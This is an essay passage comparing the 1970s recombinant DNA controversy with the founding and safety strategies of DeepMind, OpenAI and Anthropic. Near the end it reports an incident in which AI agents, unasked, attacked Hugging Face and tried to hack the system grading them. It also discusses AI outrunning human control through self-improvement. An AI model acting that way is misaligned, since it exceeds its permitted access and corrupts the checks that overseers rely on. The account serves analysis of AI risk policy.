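The first serious political challenge came in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned to build a special laboratory for recombinant DNA research. On 8 June 1976, a local weekly put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called a public hearing for 23 June, which turned out to be the day the NIH released its guidelines. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* describes residents crowding into City Hall and Vellucci warning that a creation might turn on its creator.

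In July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that required P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also created a citizens' board to advise it. A letter from the City of Cambridge (1976) shows that the city manager decided against filling the board with supporters and opponents of the research. According to Cambridge Day, the members included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a physician, and none of the members had experience in biological research.

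The board heard 75 hours of testimony and ran its proceedings like a jury. It concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. Vellucci asked for another 90 days to consider the findings, but the council gave him 30, according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*. In February 1977 the council approved the research unanimously, with Vellucci voting in favour. The dispute had halted the restricted experiments in the city for about seven months.

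Cambridge is good evidence that visible precautions could win permission. The board could adopt the federal rules and add to them instead of writing a safety policy from scratch. Its members' careers did not depend on the research, and they had heard from eminent opponents of it, yet they reached a position close to that of the scientists who wanted to continue.

Washington is a less clear case. Members of Congress introduced several bills, but none passed. Peterson attributes this to disagreement among the members and to lobbying by scientists, who wanted to keep the NIH in charge rather than an agency with real regulatory powers, such as the Environmental Protection Agency. Cohen, who had voted against the Asilomar statement, worked hard against legislation. The guidelines must have helped the lobbyists, who could point to a system that already existed. But a field with well-connected supporters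 may be able to stop a bill whether or not the public trusts the field.

New scientific evidence was also making the research look safer. Scientists at workshops in 1977 and 1978 concluded that the worst fears would not come true, and participants at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, dismissed the idea that K12 could become a dangerous gut pathogen. Biologists also discovered that the genes of higher organisms contain stretches that bacteria cannot process, so a stray animal gene was less likely to do anything in a bacterium. The NIH began relaxing the rules at the end of 1978. By 1980 newspapers were writing more about new medicines than about disasters. It is hard to say how much the biologists' good conduct contributed to this change, because the good news would probably have weakened the case for a law anyway.

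### Did the warning create the threat?

If the biologists had kept quiet, there might have been no bills to defeat. Fredrickson, who ran the NIH during the dispute, thought the scientists' voluntary restrictions had "jeopardized the freedom" their work depended on. He writes that five years of hearings, draft laws and recriminations followed Asilomar.

There is some evidence for this objection. The 1974 letter led to headlines about scientists urging a ban on genetic research. The Cambridge council used the scientists' own scale to decide what to prohibit. Without categories like P3 and P4, it would have had to ban everything or work out for itself which experiments were dangerous.

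However, people were already worried about genetic research. In 1969 a Harvard team isolated a single gene and warned the public about the misuse of genetics. *The New York Times* ran a piece headed "Playing with Biological Fire". Boston had an active branch of Science for the People, a group of radical scientists who wanted the public to have a say in such research. The new method was so easy that laboratories everywhere were taking it up. Singer and Söll had published their concerns ten months before Berg's committee did. If leading biologists had kept quiet about the dangers they knew of, somebody would probably have raised the alarm again, and those biologists would have been in a weak position to ask for trust.

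The answer affects how to judge the pause. In the reactor example, with its one-year pause and possible five-year ban, suppose the chance of a ban was 5 percent before the inventors spoke, 30 percent after their announcement and 5 percent again once they had shown how careful they were. Compared with announcing the risk and not pausing, they lost one year but avoided an expected 1.25 years of delay from a ban. Compared with never having spoken, they lost a year and left the chance of a ban unchanged. The argument that caution won the biologists permission to proceed usually relies on the first comparison, while critics of the moratorium use the second.

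Watson came to side with the critics. Grace notes that he soon firmly changed his mind about the letter he had signed, and in 1978 he published an article called "Trying to Bury Asilomar". Fredrickson argues that anyone judging Asilomar should ignore the fact that the feared organisms never appeared, because the participants could not have known they wouldn't. Watson himself had turned against the moratorium by February 1975, before most of the reassuring evidence was available. His regret shows that a well-informed insider thought the warning had done too much harm, but we can't infer from it what Congress would have done without a warning.

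### The patent

While Berg's committee was asking colleagues to hold back, Stanford was preparing to patent the method. In May 1974 *The New York Times* reported that Cohen, Boyer and John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had copied frog genes in bacteria, and suggested that bacteria might one day make insulin. Niels Reimers, who managed Stanford's patents, read the article and persuaded a hesitant Cohen to apply for a patent.

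Cohen submitted his description of the invention on 24 June. A month later he and Boyer both signed the letter calling for the moratorium. Stanford filed the application in November, with three months of the moratorium still to run. The first paper on the method had come out a year earlier and the deadline for filing was about to expire, so the timing was more innocent than it looks.

Cohen defended Stanford's patent by arguing that any profits from publicly funded research should go to the university rather than to businesses, and said he would not gain personally. Stanford also presented the patent as a safety measure. Reimers promised the NIH that the university would take "utmost care" to prevent misuse, and in 1976 Cohen told a symposium that companies would have to follow the NIH guidelines to get a licence. That would have closed a gap, because the guidelines did not bind private firms.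 But Reimers conceded that the main safeguard was the responsible conduct of scientists, not patent rights. Yi finds little evidence that the patent controlled anything, and points out that researchers at Boyer's university broke the NIH rules in 1977 while racing to copy the insulin gene.

Berg had reservations about patenting academic work and worried that news of the application might derail the discussion of safety. Two weeks before Asilomar, Stanford officials and scientists met in his office to consider abandoning the patent or giving it to another organisation. They were concerned about how it would look to seek a patent while telling other scientists to "go slow". The biologists were open with journalists about the dangers of their work, but much less open about who might make money from it. Some people at Asilomar knew about the application, but most did not. When Robert Helling,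 who co-authored the first paper, asked Cohen about it there, Cohen refused to discuss it.

The patent office accepted most of Stanford's claims about the method in an initial decision on 31 March 1975, a month after the meeting. The decision encouraged Boyer to found Genentech with Robert Swanson, a young venture capitalist, in April 1976. By the middle of that year the company had $100,000 from the investment firm Kleiner Perkins. In September 1978 its scientists used bacteria to make human insulin, and the drug company Eli Lilly signed a contract with it. Genentech first sold shares to the public in October 1980, raising about $35 million. Cohen became an adviser to a rival, Cetus, and Walter Gilbert of Harvard was involved in another, Biogen. In November 1980 Cambridge revived its citizens' board to consider factories (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*).

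The industry thus started while the strictest rules were still in force and Congress was considering new ones. Investors were evidently not put off for long. This could be because the rules reassured people, or because the prospect of cheap insulin outweighed any worry about regulation.

### Who kept control

Berg later argued that the biologists won public trust because the people with the most to gain from the experiments were the ones who pointed out the risks. Harold Green, a lawyer, told the participants at Asilomar much the same, praising the moratorium as a moral precedent for how science should deal with such issues.

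The historians and social scientists Sheldon Krimsky (*Genetic Alchemy*, 1982), Susan Wright (*Molecular Politics*, 1994) and Benjamin Hurlbut (in a 2015 essay) tell the story differently. They argue, with different emphases, that the scientists reduced a broad public question to a technical one about laboratory safety. This framing made molecular biologists the obvious people to answer it, since the problem was now how to stop bacteria from escaping. It also postponed the questions of whether anyone should engineer human genes, who should own the results and who should decide.

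The organisers of the Asilomar conference kept military uses and human genetic engineering off the agenda, as David Baltimore, one of them, announced at the opening. When they consulted Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he proposed discussing eugenics and control over the direction of research, and they did not invite him. They did invite Jonathan Beckwith, a member of Science for the People who had helped isolate a gene in 1969, but he could not come, and they turned down the younger member he suggested in his place. Science for the People sent an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public could take part, but the conference never formally discussed it.

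The NIH did more to involve outsiders. Fredrickson held public meetings with a committee that included two students, two ethicists and a judge. Wright found that critics at the NIH's hearing wanted more research on the risks, rules for private companies and more public representation. The agency still published guidelines that broadly followed its scientific advisers' recommendations.

There were practical reasons to keep the agenda narrow. The participants had three and a half days and struggled to agree even about bacteria. A debate about eugenics might have prevented them from producing any safety rules. The Cambridge board, which the scientists did not control, also let the research continue, although it too was mainly asked whether the work was safe. George Church, who worked in Gilbert's laboratory at the time and is now a geneticist at Harvard, thinks the people debating in Cambridge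 completely ignored the possibility of deliberate misuse.

Berg and his critics both think the warning helped the biologists to carry on. They disagree about whether the public gave its permission freely, after a fair account of the risks, or gave it without being asked about much of what was at stake. This disagreement makes little difference to the question of speed, since the research went ahead either way. It matters more for redirection, because a wider debate might have changed who owned the method or what people used it for.

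Yi's reassessment, published in 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, focuses more on what happened to the cautious scientists. He calls the moratorium's intention laudable but thinks the scientists behind it failed to deal with the commercial interests growing around them. He also shows that the earlier pause in Berg's laboratory gave Cohen and Boyer, who were not using tumour viruses, the chance to take the lead. Mertz had found an easy way to join DNA in 1972 and could have been the first to copy genes in bacteria. Instead, she destroyed her samples and wanted nothing more to do with recombinant DNA. Cohen and Boyer read about her technique, used it in their own experiments and became the legal inventors of gene cloning.

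## The view that fear brings in builders and money: the AI companies

Berg's laboratory gave up an experiment it thought might be dangerous, and scientists who worried less took the lead. Several founders of today's leading AI companies expected the same to happen in their field if they held back, and concluded that they should build the technology first. Ben's Bites' *A deep dive into the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI, and Anthropic*, which summarises a New York Times history, says that those who most feared AI's risks decided that they should be the ones to build it. If so, the warnings failed to slow AI and also helped create the companies that lead it.

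In February 2023 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, posted on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", credit that Yudkowsky does not want. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine about as capable as a person at nearly everything.) Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build a superhuman AI as quickly as possible. Within a few years he decided that such a machine would probably kill everyone unless people first learned to control its goals, and he has been saying so ever since. According to Altman's post, which appears in Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted With Panicked AI* (2023), Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded when the subject was far from respectable, and "was critical in the decision to start openai".

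Altman's claim about DeepMind is close to literally true, and his claim about OpenAI has some truth to it, though he had an obvious motive for teasing a critic who accused companies like his of endangering the world.

### DeepMind

Shane Legg, who had written a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, was the DeepMind founder who talked most about danger. He has described superintelligence as "something approaching absolute power". He also thought powerful AI was close, and at the end of 2011 he gave 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AI.

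Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former game designer, also had other reasons. *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, a LessWrong review of Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind, says that Hassabis wanted to surpass Newton and Einstein at understanding reality. He also identified with Ender Wiggin, the boy in a science-fiction novel who decides a war between humans and aliens.

In 2010 Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected machines to overtake humans. According to another review of Mallaby's book, on the blog Millicosm, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky there, and Yudkowsky introduced Legg and Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel had already donated to Yudkowsky's institute. His venture firm put about $2.25 million into DeepMind.

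DeepMind found its first big investor, Thiel, in a network formed by people who worried about AI, but he does not seem to have invested out of fear. Mallaby reports that Thiel liked DeepMind partly because so few people believed in it, and that he declined to invest more in late 2012 because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. Gizmodo reported that by 2025 he was giving lectures about the Antichrist, whom he pictured as an enemy of all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer".

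Some of the other early backers feared AI. Yudkowsky's essays had convinced Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. In August 2011 he told a physics conference in Copenhagen that AIs superior to humans would wipe us out, and that he wished more people would think about it. A listener described the talk the next day in a blog post, *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011). Tallinn invested in DeepMind. Elon Musk did too, and his boasting about it to Google co-founder Larry Page may have helped prompt Google to buy the company.

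By then DeepMind needed far more money than worried individuals had given it. Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis turned Mark Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg didn't see AI as more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Google could promise enough computing power, and it agreed to set up an ethics board. It bought DeepMind in early 2014, reportedly for about $400 million. After that, most of DeepMind's funding came from a technology company with ordinary reasons to want better software.

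To deal with the danger, Hassabis hoped to bring the best AI developers together in a single team, sometimes likened to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The plan could work only if other people trusted whoever ran the team.

### OpenAI

Elon Musk had tried to buy DeepMind but lost to Google, and he thought Google's co-founder Larry Page was careless about the risks. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) describes an argument between the two men at Musk's 44th birthday party in July 2015. Page said that humans would eventually merge with machines and that different kinds of intelligence would compete, with the best one winning. Musk said that the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist", a person who favours his own species.

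Altman proposed the laboratory to Musk in an email on 25 May, two months before the party, which casts doubt on the popular explanation that the quarrel led to OpenAI. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, dates the quarrel to 2013, and if he is right, it could have done so.

The email is public because Musk later sued. Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" owned by a non-profit, with start-up-style pay for the staff if it worked. He also promised to support regulation.

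A month later Altman wrote about an open letter the founders were planning, which would call for regulation. He thought it best to start the laboratory before releasing the letter, with a note saying that the new project had made him think about what constraints the world needed. He expected more people to support the letter that way.

Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also attended a DeepMind safety meeting in 2015, at the offices of Musk's rocket company. They heard DeepMind's plans and, in Mallaby's telling, used that knowledge to "double-cross" Hassabis by backing a competitor. The meeting was called to make AI safer, but it helped end the hope of a single careful project.

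The new laboratory needed money and researchers. Greg Brockman, another founder, had been planning to announce $100 million. Musk told him to say $1 billion, because anything smaller would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and offered to cover whatever other donors did not. OpenAI (2024) later said the non-profit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. The total seems to have been a small fraction of the announced sum, but by then the announcement had attracted talented people, which Musk had told Altman was its whole point.

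The emails also show how much the mission mattered to those people. OpenAI first offered its founding team $175,000 a year each, plus shares in Y Combinator, and added $100,000 after the launch. One founding researcher had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook, so joining OpenAI seemed to mean giving up a lot of money. Another, however, had an offer of only $250,000 from DeepMind. When Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing large counter-offers, he proposed a raise for everybody, but he also reported that the recruits felt great because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side.

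In February 2016 Brockman asked whether OpenAI should raise its offers to new staff, and Musk said yes out of fear of DeepMind. He said OpenAI would either get the best people in the world or be "whipped by Deepmind", and that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

Donors with a longer-standing interest in AI risk helped too. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had looked into Drexler's field, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and got a seat on its board. When the founders discussed setting up a for-profit company later that year, Altman told a colleague that Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, was irked and might give much more (Altman's guess was $100 million) if OpenAI stayed a non-profit.

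Yudkowsky hardly figures in the emails, which are about Google and DeepMind. But Altman and Musk had both read *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that develops arguments Yudkowsky had been making for years, and early in 2015 Altman had called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Yudkowsky therefore seems to have influenced OpenAI indirectly. In 2021 he wrote that OpenAI's launch had wrecked a budding spirit of cooperation and badly damaged humanity's chances of survival.

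### Anthropic

OpenAI's founders soon made the same argument against one another that they had made against Google. In September 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wrote to Musk that they shared his fear that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", and that it would therefore be a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator instead. Musk stopped funding the project. Before leaving, he suggested that OpenAI join his car company, Tesla, which he called the only path that could "hope to hold a candle to Google", according to emails reported by Fortune (2024). In 2023 he started his own AI company, xAI.

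In 2021 Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, founded Anthropic with several colleagues who had worked with him on GPT-3, OpenAI's most powerful language model at the time. They expected such models to keep improving as companies made them bigger, and they did not trust OpenAI to be careful enough as that happened. Amodei later said in an interview that it is unproductive to argue with somebody else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and carry out your own.

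Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round, which raised $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also invested. A year later Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led a round that raised another $580 million.

Bankman-Fried's investment is the least direct example of fear bringing in money. He belonged to effective altruism, a movement that asks people to do as much good as they can and to compare options by *expected value*, the chance that something will happen multiplied by how good or bad it would be. In 2013 William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, argued that taking a lucrative and somewhat morally dubious job to give the money away could do far more good than working for a charity, by his estimate forty times as much. Bankman-Fried went into finance for that reason,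 became a billionaire, and put about $500 million into Anthropic, an AI company run by people who worried about AI. In 2023 a jury convicted him of stealing his customers' money. FTX's administrators later sold the Anthropic shares for more than $1.3 billion.

| Years | Company | Early backer | Amount | Apparent reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | DeepMind | Thiel's venture firm | About $2.25 million | Liked an unpopular idea |
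| From 2015 | OpenAI | Musk | About $38 million | Feared Google's control of AI |
| 2017 | OpenAI | Open Philanthropy | $30 million | Wanted influence over safety |
| 2021 | Anthropic | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | $124 million | Lead investor feared extinction |
| 2022 | Anthropic | Bankman-Fried and others | $580 million | Concern about AI, mixed with profit |

These sums are small compared with what the companies have since raised from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and ordinary investors. But they came early, when it was much harder to attract people who only wanted a return. In 2015 hardly anyone expected OpenAI to make a profit, and most of its donors probably assumed they would never get their money back.

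The founding of Anthropic is weaker evidence that fear attracts builders than that it attracts money. Its founders were already building some of the world's most advanced models, so their fear moved them from one company to another. At OpenAI, fear of Google led people to start a new laboratory, but many of its researchers would have worked on AI anyway. Whether AI would have advanced as fast without these companies is a separate question.

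### How a warning turns into a company

Warning people about a technology's power also draws attention to its potential rewards. A machine that could overpower humanity could presumably also cure diseases, win wars and earn enormous profits. Legg's phrase about absolute power works equally well as a warning and as a sales pitch, and Altman's remark that Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI suggests that some readers took such warnings as a sales pitch. It is difficult to judge how much this mattered, because enthusiasts such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil were describing the same rewards without the warning.

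A warning also recruits people who want to help. Suppose a young programmer believes there is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill all eight billion people, and that one good laboratory could reduce this to 9.99 percent. In expected value, the laboratory would save 800,000 lives, and few other careers could match that. The calculation is the same whether the laboratory only studies safety or builds powerful systems in order to make them safe. A person who joins the second kind to work on safety also adds to its reputation and helps it attract other staff.

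Some of the money from people worried about AI went to safety research rather than to building it. Early in 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, for research on keeping AI beneficial. At the end of that year he also co-founded OpenAI, a laboratory that builds AI.

Distrust has the most obvious connection to new companies, because a founder who distrusts a rival can seem to lower the risk by competing with it. Suppose Musk puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent if Google builds superhuman AI first and at 10 percent if his own laboratory does, and his laboratory has a one in four chance of being first. If competition didn't change those figures, founding the laboratory would reduce the overall risk from 20 percent to 17.5 percent. But if competition makes both laboratories hurry, and this adds three percentage points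 to the risk whoever wins, the total is 20.5 percent, slightly higher than if he had not founded it.

The extra three points are easy to leave out because they come from how a rival responds. Anyone can also use the same reasoning. Brockman and Sutskever thought they would be safer than Musk, and Amodei thought he would be safer than Altman. In 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Even if each founder were right about his predecessor, the number of companies trying to build the dangerous machine would still go up each time.

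Some people who worry about AI accept that their own movement contributed to faster progress. Alexander Berger, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, said in an interview that the physicist Michael Nielsen thought one of the biggest effects of concern about AI risk had been to speed up progress by bringing about DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger did not say that Nielsen was right. Anthropic's defence is that a careful, leading company can change how others build the technology. This is a claim about safeguards, and it could be true even if the company also made AI arrive sooner.

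### The trial

Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft came to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. He accused them of abandoning a promise to run OpenAI as a charity. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a non-profit forever, and that Musk had sued because he could not have sole control. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk put $38 million into OpenAI during its first years. By the trial, the company was worth $852 billion.

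Altman testified that one reason for starting OpenAI was the belief that no single person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". The emails support this, at least for 2017. Brockman and Sutskever privately warned Musk about the danger of a dictatorship, at the risk of losing their richest donor, which is hard to explain as publicity.

In the same message, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that the prospect of making money in two or three years had driven their decisions. They wrote that they had not pushed Musk on control because they thought their shares were good enough. They also told Altman that they did not understand why he was so keen to be chief executive, and asked whether AGI was really his main motive. Brockman told the court that his stake in OpenAI is now worth about $30 billion.

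Another piece of evidence is an email that Altman sent to OpenAI's board in October 2022, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Altman discussed releasing a model and said one benefit would be to make it harder for new rivals to get funding. Any chief executive might want that, but so might someone who sincerely feared careless rivals, so the email does little to show whether his motive was commercial advantage or safety.

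Axios concluded that the trial had shown an industry consumed by the power struggles and profit motives that its leaders once warned about. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that nobody could really believe love of humanity was behind it. "It's power," he said. But the documents suggest that the founders feared power in other people's hands, and for someone with that fear, seeking power can also be a way to prevent disaster. The trial also confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a merger in November 2023, when OpenAI's board had briefly dismissed Altman. Anthropic, which was founded out of distrust of OpenAI, was apparently willing to consider joining it once Altman was gone.

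On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late under the statute of limitations. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, or how far a non-profit may change after making promises to donors and the public. Musk said he would appeal.

### Warnings as advertising

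A more cynical explanation is that the founders talked about danger because it was good for business. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, gave critics a word for this in a 2021 essay complaining about "criti-hype", criticism that accepts a company's exaggerated claims about its product but calls the product terrible instead of wonderful. In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw connects the idea with the writer Cory Doctorow's remarks about Facebook. People who say that its advertisements control minds are repeating what Zuckerberg would like investors to believe.

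Vice interviewed Vinsel and applied the idea to AI, observing that people who say a technology could ruin us all are often selling something. This stretches his argument a little, because he was mainly attacking academics and journalists, who do not own the products they criticise. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises his later complaint that such researchers study fashionable technologies that few people use yet and neglect the ones that are hurting people now. This complaint is about wasted attention and would hold even if every AI founder were sincere.

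Sociologists who study technological expectations, such as Harro van Lente, argue more broadly that a widely shared belief about what a technology will do helps to bring the technology about. Once enough people expect it, investors and governments fear missing out, researchers present their work as a step towards it, and each new project makes the expectation look more reasonable. The expectation need not be pleasant. Drexler's talk of unilateral disarmament is an example, though most of the money in his case went to other people.

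At OpenAI's launch, the founders tended to sound less frightened in public than in private, though we might expect the reverse if they had been using fear mainly as advertising. Musk advised Brockman to write for the general public, because it was valuable to have people rooting for them. OpenAI mostly advertised its own good character. In drafts of the opening paragraphs, it promised to benefit humanity and spread the technology widely, and did not mention extinction. In the published announcement, it did say that AI could do great damage if people built or used it badly, but the talk of dictatorship and mental stress stayed in the emails.

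Many of the people who warn also have no AI product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research made modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. When he won a Nobel Prize in 2024, he said he was proud that one of his students, Sutskever, had fired Altman (Hetzner, 2024, *New Nobel Prize winner*). It would be hard to read that remark as promotion for OpenAI. Yudkowsky's institute does depend on donations from people who share his fears, but fundraising is an unlikely motive for asking governments to shut down an industry that his richest former donor helped to start.

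A sincere warning can still speed up a technology, because an investor can act on the claim that AI will be immensely powerful without caring why someone made it. Yudkowsky's warnings were sincere, yet Thiel financed both his institute and DeepMind, and later came to regard Yudkowsky as a menace.

Hinton's case also shows that curiosity, rather than fear, can lead people to build technologies they think are dangerous. According to Mallaby, Hinton once told Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorize people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

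## The view that cautious builders change how a technology is built

Hinton admitted that he could not resist the science. Anthropic's founders give a different reason for building something they fear. They expect other people to build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does, so they think it matters who builds it and under what rules.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) traces this idea to his early years in the field. He joined in 2014 hoping AI would speed up medical research, but soon came to expect serious risks as well and faced the "basic, haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He decided that the chance of disaster depends on the builders' choices.

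### The argument in steps

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top". The argument for it has about seven steps, most of which are factual claims about rivals.

1. Many companies and governments can build powerful AI, so it will arrive whether or not Anthropic takes part. (A claim about rivals.)
2. How dangerous it is depends heavily on how its builders train, test and guard it.
3. Anthropic makes these choices more carefully than the companies that would lead in its absence. (A claim about rivals.)
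4. Much of the most useful safety research requires very capable models, so a safety-minded company needs to build them.
5. Other companies will copy safer practices, because recruits, customers and journalists reward them. (A claim about rivals.)
6. They will copy a leading company more readily than one that is behind. (A claim about rivals.)
7. The benefit outweighs the harm done by making the whole field move faster. (Partly a claim about rivals, since it depends on how much they hurry.)

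Amodei concludes that the overall risk from AI can be lower than if Anthropic did not exist.

His main evidence that companies copy each other comes from hiring. Many recruits tell Anthropic that they chose it because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to say the same to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done this, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices to fit in there, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much recruits care. A rival that makes this mistake might still improve its safeguards.

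Amodei admits "a real tension" in the strategy, because being ahead raises other companies' standards but also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards both superintelligence and better safety. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit because even Anthropic's standards are far too low. The two men disagree mostly about how much better safety practice would help. Spreading good practice is worth a lot if careful engineering and management can make AI safe, but even the most careful company may fail if nobody yet knows how to control a machine much cleverer than people.

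Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), used hypothetical numbers to make the case for staying in the race. He supposed that things have an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60 percent chance if anyone else does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely, unless the competition Anthropic adds creates more risk than its caution removes, as in the example of Musk and Google.

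### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic at first tried to avoid speeding up the field. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, a March 2023 statement, it said that for this reason it generally did not publish research on making models more capable. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March, when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

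Supporters often described Anthropic's aim as staying near the frontier without advancing it. This was difficult for a company that needed investors. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had predicted, in a fundraising document, that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and reported that it beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on standard tests. Some people in the AI safety community said they had understood that Anthropic would not release a model that advanced the frontier, though the company had never published such a promise.

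By October 2026 Anthropic's position sounded quite different. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, including one about Anthropic's comment, after a White House agreement on AI, that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better. In a footnote to his November essay, he added that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not leading. That weakens the case for being first rather than close behind.

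Anthropic's most important promise was its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which set out a series of AI Safety Levels modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. When a model became capable enough to cross a threshold, for instance by giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stronger safeguards ready. If the safeguards were late, it would pause training. Like the NIH's containment scheme for gene splicing, the policy gave researchers a reason to do safety work, because that work allowed them to continue. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the third level for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help with biological weapons.

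In February 2026 Anthropic removed its unilateral commitment to pause. Under the new version of its policy, if it is ahead of its rivals, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but it need not wait once it loses that lead. Calvin listed this as one of the commitments Anthropic had weakened, along with a separate "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility.

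The obvious criticism is that Anthropic promised to pause when it had little to lose by pausing, and withdrew the promise when it had much more to lose. Anthropic could reply, from its own theory, that if rivals will build powerful AI anyway, a careful company that stops alone leaves the work to less careful ones. But the founders already believed this in 2023, so it does not explain why they made the promise. The change also weakens the hiring argument, because recruits who choose a company for its safety policies need to expect it to keep those policies.

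Anthropic has also made decisions that put it at a disadvantage. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei listed nine of them in a reply to Calvin. In February 2026, the month the pause commitment ended, Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models, which were unusually good at hacking. It let only a small group of partners working on cyber defence use them until June, when it had stronger safeguards. Amodei thought this had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk" of a several-month lead. He also pointed to Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons, which are so strict that biologists joke about them and rivals use them as a selling point against the company.

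These are Amodei's own examples, and Mowshowitz notes that other considerations had compelled Anthropic to act in several cases. Still, an insincere company seems to have little to gain from safeguards that annoy paying biologists. The safeguards are also a clear case of redirection, because they change what users can do with a model whether or not they change when it is released.

### The call to slow down

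In September 2026, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that investing in safety was no longer enough. He called for *pacing*, or deliberately slowing but not halting the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

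His other reason was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had asked them to, and the attack was unrelated to their task. They also tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wrote that less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, so every leading company should act as if this one had happened to it.

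He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier AI company gives a team of outside evaluators continuous access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
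3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Evaluators do not slow anything down by themselves, but without them nobody outside a company could tell whether it was keeping a promise to go slowly.

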